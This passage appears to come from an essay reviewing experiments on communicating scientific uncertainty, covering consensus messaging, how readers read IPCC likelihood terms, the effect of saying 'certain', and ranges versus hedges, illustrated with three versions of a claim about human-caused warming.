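The message worked at least as well on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, probably because their first estimates were further off. This counts against the worry that confident statements only harden opposition. But Gretton and Mastroianni mention a study in which stronger agreement among experts lowered support for environmental policy among people who distrusted scientists, perhaps because they suspected collusion. The 27-country samples also weren't representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree.

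The large effect on estimates partly reflects memory, because people had just read the correct number. The number can also mislead, because the share of scientists who accept a claim isn't the probability that it is true. A reader might take "97% of scientists agree" to mean that there is a 3% chance the scientists are wrong, but if the agreement rests on strong and varied evidence, the chance of error may be far lower.

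### What people hear in probability words

Readers interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the official meanings, so people took "very likely", which means at least 90%, to mean a lower probability. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought answers closer to the official meaning.

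Readers tend to interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than the writer intended, which adds to any understatement by the writer. Suppose a scientist who is 99.9% sure of a finding calls it "very likely", and a reader takes the term to mean 75%. The odds have fallen from 999:1 to 3:1, although nobody has said anything false. For the same reason, readers tend to overestimate the risk of harms described as "very unlikely".

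Saying that something is certain can also fail to persuade people. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 people and found that they often trusted a statement less when it was described as certain than when it was stated plainly. In the first study, people imagined two men in a pub giving the distances to two towns. One simply stated a distance, while the other said "I am certain" that his figure was right. 58% thought the man who simply stated the distance was more confident. With about 160 people judging this pair, that result is only just distinguishable from an even split, but it shows no large advantage for saying "certain".

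Teigen and Juanchich explain that speakers rarely vouch for what is obvious. Nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless somebody disputes it, so listeners may take the word "certain" as a sign of disagreement or guesswork. In their later studies, people thought that plain statements rested more on evidence than statements that mentioned certainty, and that climate scientists agreed more about predictions that were stated plainly. "It is certain" did better than "I am certain".

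The word "certain" also changes how people interpret a number. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean 200 or more. If a scientist says it is certain that people have caused 1°C of warming, listeners might therefore take 1°C as a minimum.

Scientists use plain statements to mark what they regard as settled. Covitt and Anderson (2022), in *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science*, point out that claims lose their citations and qualifications as they move from journals into textbooks, and that physicists don't cite Newton when they use F = ma. Covitt and Anderson worry that students who read only textbooks will think all science is this secure. People can learn what is settled from plain statements only if they also see scientists hedge about claims that aren't.

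### Whether people end up better calibrated

Measures of trust and belief can't show whether a hedge helped people judge the evidence. Suppose readers start out 90% sure of two claims, an established one that deserves 99.9% and a frontier one that deserves 60%. A hedge that lowers both to 80% leaves readers worse informed about the established claim and better informed about the frontier one. Their expected logarithmic score worsens by about 0.12 on the first and improves by about 0.21 on the second. Hedging only the frontier claim would keep the improvement and avoid the loss. An experimenter who measured only average belief would miss this difference between the claims, because belief in each fell by the same 10 points.

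Budescu's study comes closest to a test of calibration, because it compared the probabilities people gave with the intended ones. Većkalov and colleagues also had a correct answer to compare against, the share of scientists who agree, but that share is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence.

In one experiment on numerical ranges, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range for unemployment half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The wider range should have made the figure seem less certain, but the width had no clear effect. Whether a caveat said "slightly higher or lower" or "a lot higher or lower" also made no clear difference. People noticed that there was doubt but didn't register how much, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

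The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the range of 3.7% to 4.1% included the old figure, so unemployment might not have risen at all. Readers may have missed this. The researchers asked whether readers trusted the figure, not whether they believed unemployment had risen. The earlier "minimum" and "maximum" were also misleading, because they were the ends of a 95% confidence interval and the true number could lie outside them.

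A range may preserve trust partly because people make little use of it. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites earlier risk research in which laypeople largely ignored or misunderstood confidence intervals. Giving the range is still more honest than leaving it out, but it doesn't guarantee readers will know how sure to be.

Most of these experiments also don't directly address the dispute about established science. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes doubt about a number from doubt about the quality of the science behind it. The experiments on ranges and caveats concern doubt about numbers, and people may react quite differently to "We could be wrong about evolution," which questions the science itself. A better test would show people established and frontier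 claims, with and without hedges, and ask how likely each claim is to be true.

### One claim in three versions

A scientist who wants to tell the public what causes global warming could say any of the following:

1. "Human activity is warming the planet."
2. "The evidence suggests that human activity is warming the planet, but science is never certain and we could be wrong."
3. "Human activity is warming the planet. What is still uncertain is how much: the best estimate is 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century, and it is probably between 0.8°C and 1.3°C."

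Teigen and Juanchich's participants often found plain statements more credible than ones that claimed to be certain, which supports the bare assertion. Adding that nearly all climate scientists agree would correct a common mistake but change few people's minds about the cause. There is little danger that later news will contradict the confident message, because scientists are very unlikely to withdraw this claim. But the sentence doesn't mention the amount of warming, so someone who later hears that an estimate has changed may think scientists have changed their minds about the cause.

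The general hedge has the least support. It resembles the verbal caveats that lowered trust in a figure and sometimes in its source, and a similar remark that science is never certain failed to restore trust in the Spanish experiment. The hedge might reduce the damage if the claim turned out to be false, but the chance of that is tiny. Readers also can't use it to tell this claim from a new finding, because scientists would describe the new finding in the same words.

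The version with a firm core and a stated margin does better, since giving a range around a figure has reduced trust in the source little or not at all, and in the sea level experiment it increased trust. Van der Bles's first experiment included the rise in global temperature, and people reacted to the range there much as they did for unemployment and tigers. The scientist should likely replace "probably" with the IPCC's figure of at least 66%, given how people interpret such words. She should also avoid ending by saying that the full consequences can't be known, because in the sea level experiment such a remark wiped out the gain in trust.

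None of these experiments compared all three versions or checked whether readers keep the two parts of the last version separate. Some readers might see "uncertain" and become less sure that people are causing the warming. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers both how likely it is that human activity is warming the planet and how much warming it has caused.
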